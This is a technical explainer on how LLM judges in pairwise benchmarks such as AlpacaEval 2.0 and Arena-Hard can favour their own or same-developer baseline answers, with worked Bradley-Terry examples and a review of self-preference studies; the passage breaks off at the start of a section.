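# When the Automated Judge Is Also the Baseline in Pairwise Evaluation of Language Models

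## How a win rate is computed, and where judge and baseline are the same model

Pairwise evaluation scores language models on requests that have no single right answer, such as drafting a letter or explaining a piece of code. A judge compares two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one. People are the most trusted judges, but they are slow and expensive, so since 2023 many developers have used another language model instead. Benchmarks built this way usually compare every model under test, the challenger, with the same model, the baseline (called the anchor or reference model in some papers). The challenger's win rate is the share of requests on which the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's.

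In several widely used benchmarks, the judge and the baseline are the same model (an exact overlap) or come from the same company (a same-developer overlap). This can bias the results because judges are often influenced by who wrote an answer. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards models from the judge's developer or models trained on the judge's outputs. When the judge and baseline overlap, these preferences would favour the baseline, which every challenger is compared against. That could lower all the challengers' scores by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged, or it could hurt some challengers more than others.

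### From two answers to a percentage

A run starts from a fixed list of prompts. The benchmark's maintainers generated the baseline's answers once and stored them, so only the challenger has to write anything new. For each prompt, a script pastes the prompt and the two answers into a template, without the models' names, and sends it to the judge. The script then turns the judge's reply into a number: 1 if the challenger won, 0 if it lost, one half for a tie. The average over all prompts is the win rate. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a paper on steering models towards safe behaviour, gives the formula in its plainest form, with W wins and T ties on N prompts:

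WR = 100 × (W + 0.5 T) / N

Judges tend to favor the answer shown first, so a benchmark can shuffle the order at random for each prompt, or run the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time.

Some benchmarks skip the plain verdict and record how strongly the judge leans, as a probability between 0 and 1. An invented run of five prompts shows the difference:

| Prompt | Challenger's answer shown | Judge's probability for the challenger | Plain verdict |
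|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.95 | win |
| 2 | second | 0.60 | win |
| 3 | first | 0.50 | tie |
| 4 | second | 0.10 | loss |
| 5 | first | 0.55 | win |

Counting verdicts gives 100 × (3 + 0.5) / 5 = 70%. Averaging the probabilities gives 2.70 / 5 = 54%, since the narrow wins on prompts 2 and 5 now count for little more than ties. Now suppose the judge also wrote the baseline's answers, and that this lowers the challenger's probability by 0.12 on each of the three close prompts. The average probability falls from 54% to about 47%, but the verdict count falls from 70% to 20%, because all three close prompts turn into losses. Using only five prompts exaggerates the effect, but a benchmark that counts only verdicts is more sensitive to a small bias, because the bias can flip close verdicts.

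Using more prompts reduces the random error in a win rate. On 805 prompts, the size of the benchmark described next, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points if every verdict is either a win or a loss. Using more prompts does not reduce any bias in the judge, but only allows it to be measured more precisely.

### AlpacaEval

Researchers at Stanford University released AlpacaEval in 2023 as a cheap test for models still in development. Its 805 instructions come from several earlier collections, and most are simple. In the first version, the baseline was text-davinci-003, an older model, and the default judge was GPT-4. Both came from OpenAI, but the baseline was so weak that the shared developer hardly mattered. On the short leaderboard in AlpacaEval's documentation, GPT-4 beat the baseline 95.3% of the time and Anthropic's Claude beat it 88.4% of the time, which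 leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

On 3 January 2024 the maintainers moved to AlpacaEval 2.0 and replaced both the judge and the baseline with GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview). The judge sees the instruction and the two answers, labelled "m" and "M", in random order. It replies with a single token, the label of the better answer. The script computes the score from the probabilities the judge assigned to the two labels, not from the label it chose. If 80% of the probability is on the challenger's label, the challenger scores 0.8 on that instruction. If the two answers are identical, each scores 0.5.

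*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as 100 times the expected value of this preference over the instructions. It identifies two properties that any later correction should keep. Swapping challenger and baseline turns a score of w into 100 − w, and the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself. The length-controlled win rate, the leaderboard's default score since March 2024, keeps both properties while adjusting for differences in answer length.

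Version 2.0 also changed which scores the judge's self-preference would affect. In the first version, GPT-4 judged its own answers when it appeared as a challenger, so any self-preference would have raised only its own score. In version 2.0, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is also the baseline. Its own entry is therefore fixed at 50%, and any self-preference lowers every other model's score. On the leaderboard of 19 March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a raw win rate of 29.0%. The 21-point gap between it and the baseline may reflect both answer quality and the judge's preference for its own answers, and a single win rate cannot separate the two.

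### Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, the ranking by human votes that most studies of automated judges compare their results with. Visitors to its website type any request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one before learning the models' names (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. It is now called Arena and has more than 82 million votes, according to its news page.

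To turn votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength, ξ, and sets the probability that model m beats model m′ at

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m))

Only the difference in strengths matters. Equal strengths give a probability of one half.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt for qualities such as specificity and required expertise, and drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The resulting 500 prompts are harder and more technical than AlpacaEval's. The baseline is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The default judge is gpt-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4 Turbo model that is both judge and baseline in AlpacaEval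 2.0.

The judging is also more elaborate. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two candidates with it and picks one of five labels, ranging from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", with a tie in the middle. A heavy loss counts more than a narrow one. The judge evaluates each prompt twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, for 1,000 judgments per challenger. Li and colleagues then fit a Bradley-Terry model and resample the judgments to get confidence intervals.

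In this design, the judge's own answer enters the comparison even though the baseline is a different model, so a candidate that resembles what GPT-4 Turbo would have written may have an advantage whichever side it is on. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which systematically varies Arena-Hard's judge, includes a version of the prompt that drops the judge's own answer, but that version also drops the written explanation and other instructions. A plain Bradley-Terry fit does not dilute a judge's favour for the baseline in Arena-Hard. In Chatbot Arena, the fit combines a model's results against many opponents, but every Arena-Hard comparison includes the same baseline, so the fit only rescales the win rates without changing their order.

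### Which judge meets which baseline

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) combines the main benchmarks of this kind in one software package and lists each benchmark's judge and baseline in an appendix. The table's entries come from that appendix, except for AlpacaEval 1, which I added from its own documentation. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and its judge usually grades one answer at a time, though there is also a pairwise mode. m-Arena-Hard is Arena-Hard translated into 23 languages.

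| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Original judge | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | exact |
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | same developer |
| MT-Bench, pairwise mode | 80 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | same developer |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | same developer |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 750 with the row below | o3-mini (OpenAI) | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | same developer if GPT-4.1 judges |
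| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | see the row above | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | same developer if Gemini 2.5 judges |
| m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 per language | Aya Expanse 8B (Cohere) | GPT-4o | none |
| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | 498 per language | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | GPT-4o | none |

Arena-Hard v2.0 is unusual. Its configuration file sets GPT-4.1 as the default judge, while the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. GPT-4.1 shares a developer with the baseline only on the hard prompts, and Gemini 2.5 only on the creative ones.

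Whether the judge and baseline overlap therefore depends more on the particular run than on the benchmark. Lushtaku and colleagues generated the Gemini 2.5 Flash answers for m-Arena-Hard v2.0 themselves, and in their case study they used Google's open model Gemma 4 as the judge for all the benchmarks. This removed the overlap from AlpacaEval but introduced one into m-Arena-Hard v2.0, where a Google model now judged challengers against a Google baseline. They name self-preference as one problem with relying on a single fixed baseline, and their package also offers ratings that combine human votes with a model's judgments.

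### Why the designers accepted it

AlpacaEval's maintainers chose GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, and their documentation gives separate reasons for the two choices. They wanted a stronger baseline, to make the test harder and closer to the state of the art. They also wanted a better and cheaper judge, and GPT-4 Turbo cost about half as much as GPT-4. An AlpacaEval evaluation costs under $10 and takes less than three minutes, while Li and colleagues put the cost of Arena-Hard at $20 per model. For AlpacaEval's first version, the maintainers paid crowd workers $300 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $13.60 for GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the human annotators on 69.2% of examples, while a single human agreed with the majority on 65.7%.

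The designers' main defence, though, was that the rankings matched human ones. The usual measure is rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same models and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's coefficient works from the differences d between each model's two ranks, and for n models without ties it equals

1 − 6 Σd² / (n³ − n)

Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of models that two orderings rank the same way minus the number they rank opposite ways, all divided by the total number of pairs. If people and a benchmark order five models identically except that the top two are swapped, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs agree, so Kendall's is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

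Across 38 models, Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena of 0.94 for raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates and 0.98 for length-controlled ones. Across 20 leading models, Li and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.93 for Arena-Hard and 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, with Kendall coefficients of 0.80 and 0.78 respectively.

These correlations are high enough to make it unlikely that overlap scrambles a whole leaderboard, but they are much weaker evidence about any one model. Suppose a judge ranks 38 models exactly as humans do, except that the judge's bias lifts one model five places and pushes five others down by one each. The sum of squared differences is 30, and Spearman's coefficient falls only to 0.997. A benchmark can therefore badly misplace a model related to the judge and still report a nearly perfect correlation. The coefficient also depends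 on which models are compared, because models that range from very weak to very strong are easier to order than models that are close together. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges on the 20 models with the most battles in a recent release of Arena data, using 100 prompts. The prompted judges reached only 0.67 to 0.78, with very wide confidence intervals.

AlpacaEval's maintainers knew that judges rate text similar to their own more highly, and chose not to correct for it. In their view, length was the bigger problem, three different judges had ranked a handful of models identically, and the bias mostly concerned a single model on the leaderboard. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because that model, GPT-4 Turbo, is the baseline and takes part in every comparison.

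### The benchmarks in 2026

OpenAI has since withdrawn the models on which both benchmarks depend. Its *Deprecations* page gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0314. The page lists gpt-4-1106-preview again under 23 October, but a developer who commented on OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* forum post reported that the model was already gone. The October list also includes o3-mini and the version of GPT-4o that judged m-Arena-Hard v2.0. A thread title on the OpenAI Developer Forum gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1, the default judge for Arena-Hard v2.0.

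An evaluation can still use a retired baseline model, because its answers are stored as text, but it needs a working judge to score new answers. The original AlpacaEval 2.0 judge is no longer available through OpenAI's public service, so a new score requires either special access or a substitute judge. With a substitute, the judge and baseline are no longer the same model, but they still share a developer if the substitute is another OpenAI model, as it often is.

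The AlpacaEval leaderboard has gone longer without an update. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page, dates the last update to 27 December 2024 and mentions only small maintenance since, including an option added in August 2025 to judge with GPT-4.1. The EvalScope toolkit still documents the retired GPT-4 Turbo judge as its default.

Researchers still use these benchmarks, mostly to compare methods of training small models on human or automated preferences. *AERO* (2026), a paper from November, uses length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 as its main external test and names GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. It does not specify which version was the judge; a later version, from April 2024, was due to remain available until October. For Arena-Hard, the paper uses GPT-4.1 to compare challengers' answers with the old ones from GPT-4-0314, and warns that the scores are comparable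 only within the study.

Other papers keep the name but change more of the procedure. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses only the first 200 AlpacaEval prompts to save money, which doubles the standard error. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to compare each trained model with its own untrained starting point, so the judge no longer grades its own answers. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) instead uses GPT-4o as the judge, as one of the two opponents and as the teacher of the models under test, and cautions that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena does not carry over to its set-up. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports Arena-Hard v2.0 results with GPT-4.1 as the main judge and a second model as a check.

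These papers use win rates for a different purpose than a public leaderboard does. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports length-controlled win rates of 19.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a standard preference-training method and 22.7% for the same model trained with the paper's own variant. The paper's claim depends on the 3.5-point difference between the two, not on how accurately either figure measures the distance to GPT-4 Turbo. Using the same model as judge and baseline threatens that claim only if the judge's favour for the baseline lowers one win rate more than the other.

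## Theory: what the overlap does to scores and rankings

When a language model is the judge, the strength that the Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor combines the quality of the competitor's answers with how much that judge favors them for other reasons. Separating the two takes one extra term per model and shows which distortions a new baseline would fix and which require a new judge.

### Splitting strength into quality and favour

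The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A win rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% about 0.4 and 90% about 2.2. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two strengths, so advantages add up. Call the challenger m, the baseline b and the judge j. Now replace m's strength with its quality, q_m, plus the judge's favour for it, s_jm. Do the same for the baseline, and multiply the total by a number a_j for how sharply the judge discriminates:

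log-odds that j prefers m to b = a_j × [(q_m − q_b) + (s_jm − s_jb)]

Favour has the same units as quality. If s_jb is 0.4, a rival's answers have to be 0.4 better than the baseline's before the judge rates the two as equal. A judge with a_j near 0 picks almost at random, while a large a_j turns small differences into lopsided results. When the judge and baseline are the same model, s_jb is the judge's self-preference, and it enters every comparison in the benchmark. When they only share a developer, s_jb is family preference.

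No single paper states the equation in quite this form, but its parts have precedents. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the quality gap by a number for each judge but has no favour term. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) adds the judge's affinity for one model minus its affinity for the other, without the multiplier. The most general version is in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which splits each judge's scores into sensitivity to the panel's consensus and a remainder specific to that judge.

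"Quality" here means whatever a neutral judge would reward, which nobody observes directly. A judge's favour is a departure from some standard, and it is a bias only if that standard is sound. In an example from Yu and colleagues, answer A to a coding question is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert prefers A to B, two general-purpose judges prefer B, and pooling the three gives A only a 31% chance of beating B. Measured against the panel, the expert favours A, but the expert is right.

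### How far the overlap lowers scores

Suppose a judge has a_j = 1 and a self-preference of 0.4, and neither favours nor disfavours a challenger that is exactly as good as the baseline. The challenger's log-odds of winning are −0.4, so it scores 40.1% instead of 50%. To reach 50%, it would have to be good enough to score 59.9% with a neutral judge. This makes beating the baseline a stricter test. A challenger that scores above 50% is probably better than the baseline, but one that scores 45% may be better too.

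The same offset costs different challengers different amounts:

| Win rate with a neutral judge | Win rate with an offset of 0.4 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 3.1 |
| 30% | 22.3% | 7.7 |
| 50% | 40.1% | 9.9 |
| 70% | 61.0% | 9.0 |
| 90% | 85.8% | 4.2 |

The loss is largest for models close to the baseline, which are usually the ones people most want to compare with it. The 0.4 figure is illustrative, but estimates of family preference are similar. Katoch and colleagues report 0.41 for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, and *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.27 to 0.30 across four families of open models.

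Claude 3 Opus had a raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 29.0%. If GPT-4 Turbo's self-preference were 0.4 in log-odds, and the prompts were all alike, a neutral judge would have given Claude about 38%. Self-preference would then explain 9 of the 21 points by which Claude fell short of 50%, and quality would explain the other 12.

A more discerning judge does not necessarily help. If a_j is 2 instead of 1, an equally good challenger facing the same self-preference scores 31.0%, because a higher a_j magnifies both the self-preference and the quality gap. Only a smaller s_jb reduces the offset relative to real differences in quality.

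### When two challengers change places

To compare two challengers, X and Y, subtract one's log-odds from the other's. Both contain the same baseline terms, so these cancel:

a_j × [(q_X − q_Y) + (s_jX − s_jY)]

If each model has a single strength that applies to every prompt, no amount of judge bias toward the baseline can change the order of the challengers. The order changes only if the judge favours a weaker challenger over a stronger one by more than the difference in their quality.

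Suppose a neutral judge would give X 55% against the baseline and Y 50%. X is unrelated to the actual judge, but Y comes from the judge's developer or was trained on the judge's outputs, and the judge favours it by 0.3. The judge's self-preference is again 0.4.

| | Neutral judge | Actual judge, own answers as baseline | Actual judge, equally good neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
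| Y | 50.0% | 47.5% | 57.4% |

X is better than Y by 0.2 in log-odds, but the judge's bias towards Y is larger, so Y ranks higher. A neutral baseline restores X's score to 55.0% but still leaves Y ranked above X. It also makes Y's score less accurate. In the original design, Y scored only 2.5 points too low because the judge's bias towards the baseline slightly outweighed its bias towards Y. With the neutral baseline, Y scores 7.4 points too high. Changing the baseline therefore corrects the scores of models unrelated to the judge, but correcting the ranking requires a different judge.

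On a crowded leaderboard, a judge that favours one model slightly more than another can change their order. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 snapshot that Awuni and colleagues examined, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.09 percentage points, which is only about 0.04 in log-odds near the middle of the scale. A judge that favoured the lower-ranked of two such neighbours by 0.05 in log-odds could swap them.

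Self-preference is usually less likely to explain the results of papers that compare training methods. The two Llama models from Qu and colleagues, at 19.2% and 22.7%, are 0.21 apart in log-odds. Without a constant self-preference of 0.4, they would score about 26.2% and 30.5%, so such a bias would make the new method look slightly less effective than it is. To produce the result by favour alone, the judge would have to favour one variant by 0.21 more than the other. That seems unlikely for two versions of the same model trained in similar ways, unless one method makes the answers more like the judge's own. The risk is greater when the judge also supplied the training data for one model but not the other.

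### How a constant offset can reorder challengers

So far we have assumed that each model has a single strength across all prompts. Real models are better at some tasks than others, and this variation can produce a wrong ranking in a second way, even if the judge favours no challenger.

A win rate averages probabilities, and the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep near 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. Suppose challenger P is slightly better than the baseline on every prompt, with log-odds of 0.1. Challenger Q is far better on half the prompts, with log-odds of +3, and far worse on the other half, with −3. The judge favours neither of them, but it favours the baseline by the same amount on every prompt:

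| Judge's favour for the baseline | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.12 | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.4 | 42.6% | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 46.1% |

P leads when there is no offset, but its contests are all close and so fall on the steep part of the curve, where a small offset lowers P's score more than five times as much as Q's. The two are level by an offset of 0.12, and at 0.8 Q leads by 13 points. A benchmark that counted only which answer the judge thought more likely to be better would exaggerate this effect. An offset of 0.8 would then take P's score from 100% to 0% and leave Q's at 50%.

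Q is an extreme case, since log-odds of ±3 mean it wins on 95% of one kind of prompt and 5% of the other. If its log-odds were ±1 (73% and 27%), the offset would have to reach almost 0.5 before Q overtook P. The effect therefore matters mainly for challengers that are close overall but good at very different things.

Such pairs exist. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to predict separate Bradley-Terry strengths for each prompt. The model improved on a single average leaderboard by several times as much as that leaderboard improved on assigning every outcome the same probability. The paper also points out that a win rate averaged over prompts "no longer follows a simple logistic model", even if Bradley-Terry holds for each prompt. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen,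 2026) found that developers improve most where they lag behind competitors but keep advantages in particular categories.

A very strong baseline also pushes many comparisons onto the flat part of the curve, even when the judge is unbiased. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o3 as a baseline, and o3 beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts. A judge that favours the baseline has a similar effect, because it makes the baseline behave like a stronger opponent.

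A Bradley-Terry fit to the overall results keeps the order of the win rates, so it does not undo the reversal. Averaging each prompt's log-odds would undo it, since P would then stay 0.1 ahead of Q whatever the offset. But a few very confident judgments would dominate the score, because a probability of 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9, compared with 4.6 for 99%.

### Why one judge and one baseline cannot reveal the offset

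With one judge and one baseline, we cannot estimate s_jb from the benchmark's own results and subtract it. Adding 0.4 to the baseline's quality and subtracting 0.4 from the judge's favour for it leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so a strong baseline with a neutral judge can produce the same leaderboard as a weaker baseline with a judge that favours it.

In AlpacaEval's regression for length-controlled win rates, Dubois and colleagues drop the baseline's parameters because the baseline never changes, so the challengers' parameters can absorb them. This is harmless if the aim is only to predict the judge's preferences. But each challenger's fitted strength then also includes the baseline's quality and the judge's favour for it, in unknown proportions.

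The baseline's score of 50% against itself is not evidence that the judge is neutral. Both sides of that comparison have the same quality and receive the same favour, so the log-odds are 0 even if the judge is heavily biased. Swapping the order of the answers removes a preference for the first or second position, but not a preference for a particular author.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* If every answer has its own unknown quality, comparisons alone cannot separate that quality from the judge's liking for a fixed feature of the answer. Their experiments concern elaborate wording, but the paper lists authorship by a model from the judge's own family as another such feature. To check the result on real judgments, they set the size of the bias to different values and refitted everything else each time. In all 48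 collections of answers, the fit was equally good at every value, and enlarging the collections to include up to 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

The researchers separated the two sides by presenting the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, which had to be equal in quality. The equivalent for self-preference would be to present the same answer in the judge's words and in another model's. That is harder to arrange, because rewording an answer can also make it better or worse.

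A statistical program may still report separate estimates for quality and favour, but how it separates them then depends on an assumption built into the method. The estimate of 0.41 from Katoch and colleagues may be an example. They describe their data as GPT-4's judgments and fit the model with a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero. If GPT-4 was the only judge, how much of the OpenAI models' success counted as favour depended on that penalty, not on the data. The paper gives confidence intervals for position and length effects but not for this one. According to a figure caption, models affiliated with the judge's provider received the largest upward corrections, although removing a judge's favour should lower their scores. The corrections also cover position and length, so this is not necessarily an error, but the 0.41 is better read as a rough indication than as a measurement.

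Outside information is therefore necessary, and it can come from a reference score for each answer or from a second judge. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use reference scores. They predict a judge's score from a human one, allowing each judge its own leniency and sensitivity to quality, and count anything the judge adds to its own answers beyond this prediction as self-preference. In their example, two answers both have a human score of 0.5, but the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. Without the human scores, the same bias would be hard to see if the judge's answers were worse than its rivals' and would look too large if they were better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) more simply subtracts trusted "gold" judgments from the judge's scores for its own answers. Both methods require good reference scores.

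### Measuring the offset with a second judge

Suppose a judge k, unrelated to the baseline, also compares m with b. Subtracting k's log-odds from j's removes the effect of the difference in quality, provided that both judges are equally sensitive to it. The result is still ambiguous, because a bias in j towards b would lower m's log-odds, a bias towards m would raise them, and the two can cancel. Adding a third model, c, resolves this ambiguity.

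Write L_j(m, b) for the log-odds that judge j prefers m to b. Each judge compares m with b and m with c, on the same prompts and using the same stored answers. Subtracting one of j's results from the other gives

L_j(m, b) − L_j(m, c) = a_j × [(q_c − q_b) + (s_jc − s_jb)]

The challenger has dropped out, along with any favour the judge has for it. The same subtraction for judge k gives an expression with the same quality gap, q_c − q_b. If both judges have the same sharpness, a, subtracting k's expression from j's removes that gap too:

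D = −a × [(s_jb − s_kb) − (s_jc − s_kc)]

This is the double difference. If k favours neither b nor c, and j does not favour c, it reduces to −a × s_jb, the offset that the overlap causes.

An invented example shows the effect of including the third model. Model m has quality 0, b has 0.5 and c has 0.2. Judge j is the same model as b and favours its own answers by 0.4 and m's by 0.3. Judge k is neutral, and both judges have a sharpness of 1.

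| | m against b | m against c | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge j | 35.4% (log-odds −0.6) | 52.5% (+0.1) | −0.7 |
| Judge k | 37.8% (log-odds −0.5) | 45.0% (−0.2) | −0.3 |

The judges differ by only 0.1 in the first column, so j would seem almost neutral from that column alone. The double difference gives the correct answer, −0.7 − (−0.3) = −0.4.

Awuni and colleagues used the published method closest to this one. They had judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from every pair of families, and they measured family preference in two ways. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen by 16.0 points and the Yi judge did not favour Yi at all. But these results had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' general strength, since Qwen's answers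 did well with every judge and Yi's did badly. The researchers then held the candidate fixed and compared the support it got from its own family's judge with the support it got from the other three. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

That design uses average support instead of log-odds, and no judge graded its own answers, so it measures family preference. But it removes quality differences in the same way and rests on similar assumptions.

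The most demanding assumption is that the judges are equally sharp. If they are not, part of the quality gap between b and c remains after the subtraction. In the example above, a judge k twice as sharp would have a difference of −0.6 instead of −0.3, and the estimated offset would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Real judges vary by far more than a factor of two. Xu, Tan and colleagues estimated sharpness values from 0.046 to 3.511 across a deliberately mixed panel of eight, and the values still varied almost eightfold without the weakest judge, whose verdicts were close to random. Comparisons among models unrelated to either judge can show the ratio of the two judges' sharpness, which is enough to put their results on the same scale. A simpler precaution is to choose a c about as good as b, which keeps the quality gap small.

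The method also measures favour only relative to the second judge. If k learned from j's outputs and favours b by 0.2, the double difference is 0.2 instead of 0.4. If both judges share a preference for long answers, that preference cancels out, even if it helps the baseline. But if j is better than k at recognising the strengths of b's answers, the method counts that as favour. Using several judges from different developers makes it less likely that one unusual judge determines the result, but it does not remove a preference they all share.

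The derivation also requires log-odds to add up from one comparison to the next, which they cannot do if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found such circular preferences on some prompts. Human votes depart from the rule more mildly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between related models were more decisive than Bradley-Terry predicts. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for versions of one model and 1.12 times as large for different generations from the same developer. At 1.37, a predicted 70% becomes 76%. If language-model judges behave similarly, a challenger m related to b but not to c would no longer cancel out of the double difference, so m should be unrelated to both.

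One test of this is to have each judge compare b with c directly, rather than through m. Under the model, the direct and indirect results should match. Bakshi and colleagues ran this kind of check on the human votes. For unrelated models, the direct and indirect log-odds agreed almost exactly, with a slope of 0.99, compared with 1.28 for versions of the same model. Another test is to repeat the double difference with several challengers, which should all give roughly the same offset.

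Overall win rates are too coarse for calculating the double difference if challengers are uneven across prompts. In the earlier example, a favour of 0.8 for the baseline lowered Q's win rate only from 50% to 46.1%, a change of 0.16 in log-odds, so a double difference based on Q's overall win rates would find a fifth of the true offset. Where the judge reports probabilities, as in AlpacaEval, the difference is better calculated prompt by prompt, or at least within groups of similar prompts.

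The estimate also carries random error from each of the four results it combines. On 805 prompts, with plain verdicts and win rates near 50%, each log-odds has a standard error of about 0.07. If the errors are independent, the double difference has a standard error of about 0.14, and its 95% interval extends 0.28 in each direction. One challenger is then enough to detect a self-preference of 0.4 but not 0.2. Averaging over many challengers narrows the interval, but more slowly than the number of comparisons suggests, because every estimate reuses the same answers from b and c.

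## Controlled experiments: do models favour their own answers beyond their quality?

A judge that picks its own answer over another model's may be right. Developers usually choose strong models as judges, and strong models write good answers, so a judge can prefer its own answers in most comparisons without being biased. To separate bias from quality, researchers have compared judges' choices with human votes, known solutions and the verdicts of other models. The results range from a strong preference for the judge's own answers to a clear preference against them.

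### Human votes as the standard

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared the win rates that people and model judges gave six chat models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. If the 10% means percentage points, it corresponds to about 0.4 in log-odds near a 50% win rate.

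The researchers did not conclude that the judges were biased towards their own answers, because the judges also rated some other models more highly than people did and the data were limited. They added that a controlled experiment would be difficult, since rewriting an answer in a different style can change its quality.

For judges that give scores instead of picking winners, *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) defines the bias as how far, on average, the model's score for its own output exceeds the output's true quality, ideally as rated by human annotators. By this definition, a judge that scores every model too high looks biased towards itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues object to methods that assume model and human scores have the same distribution. Another common shortcut subtracts the judge's average score for other models from its average score for itself. This removes the effect of scoring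 everyone too high, but it counts any real superiority as bias.

### Problems with a known solution

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where a script can check each answer. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

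The researchers then looked at the prompts where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two figures:

- **Legitimate ratio:** when the judge preferred its own answer, how often that answer was the correct one.
- **Harmful rate:** when the judge's own answer was the wrong one, how often the judge preferred it anyway.

Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, had a legitimate ratio of about 97% in mathematics and a harmful rate of 86.2%. Both figures can be true because the model seldom failed a problem that its opponent solved, but when it did, it usually still preferred its own answer. Its harmful rate was 73.5% on the multiple-choice questions and 62.7% on the programming tasks.

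The 86.2% harmful rate is a plain average over seven opponents and depends heavily on the weak ones. For five of the seven, the rate was 100%. Small models such as Llama-3.2-1B rarely solve a problem that a 72-billion-parameter model misses, so those five figures are probably based on very few prompts. Against the two strongest opponents, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the harmful rates were 53.3% and 50.0%.

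The legitimate ratio also depends on the opponent. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to GPT-4o's correct one only 20.7% of the time. But GPT-4o was right so much more often that these mistakes still outnumbered Qwen's justified choices of its own answer, making the legitimate ratio 45.0%.

More fundamentally, a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution. It might then prefer a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, and the harmful rate would count this as self-preference.

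### Verdicts from other models

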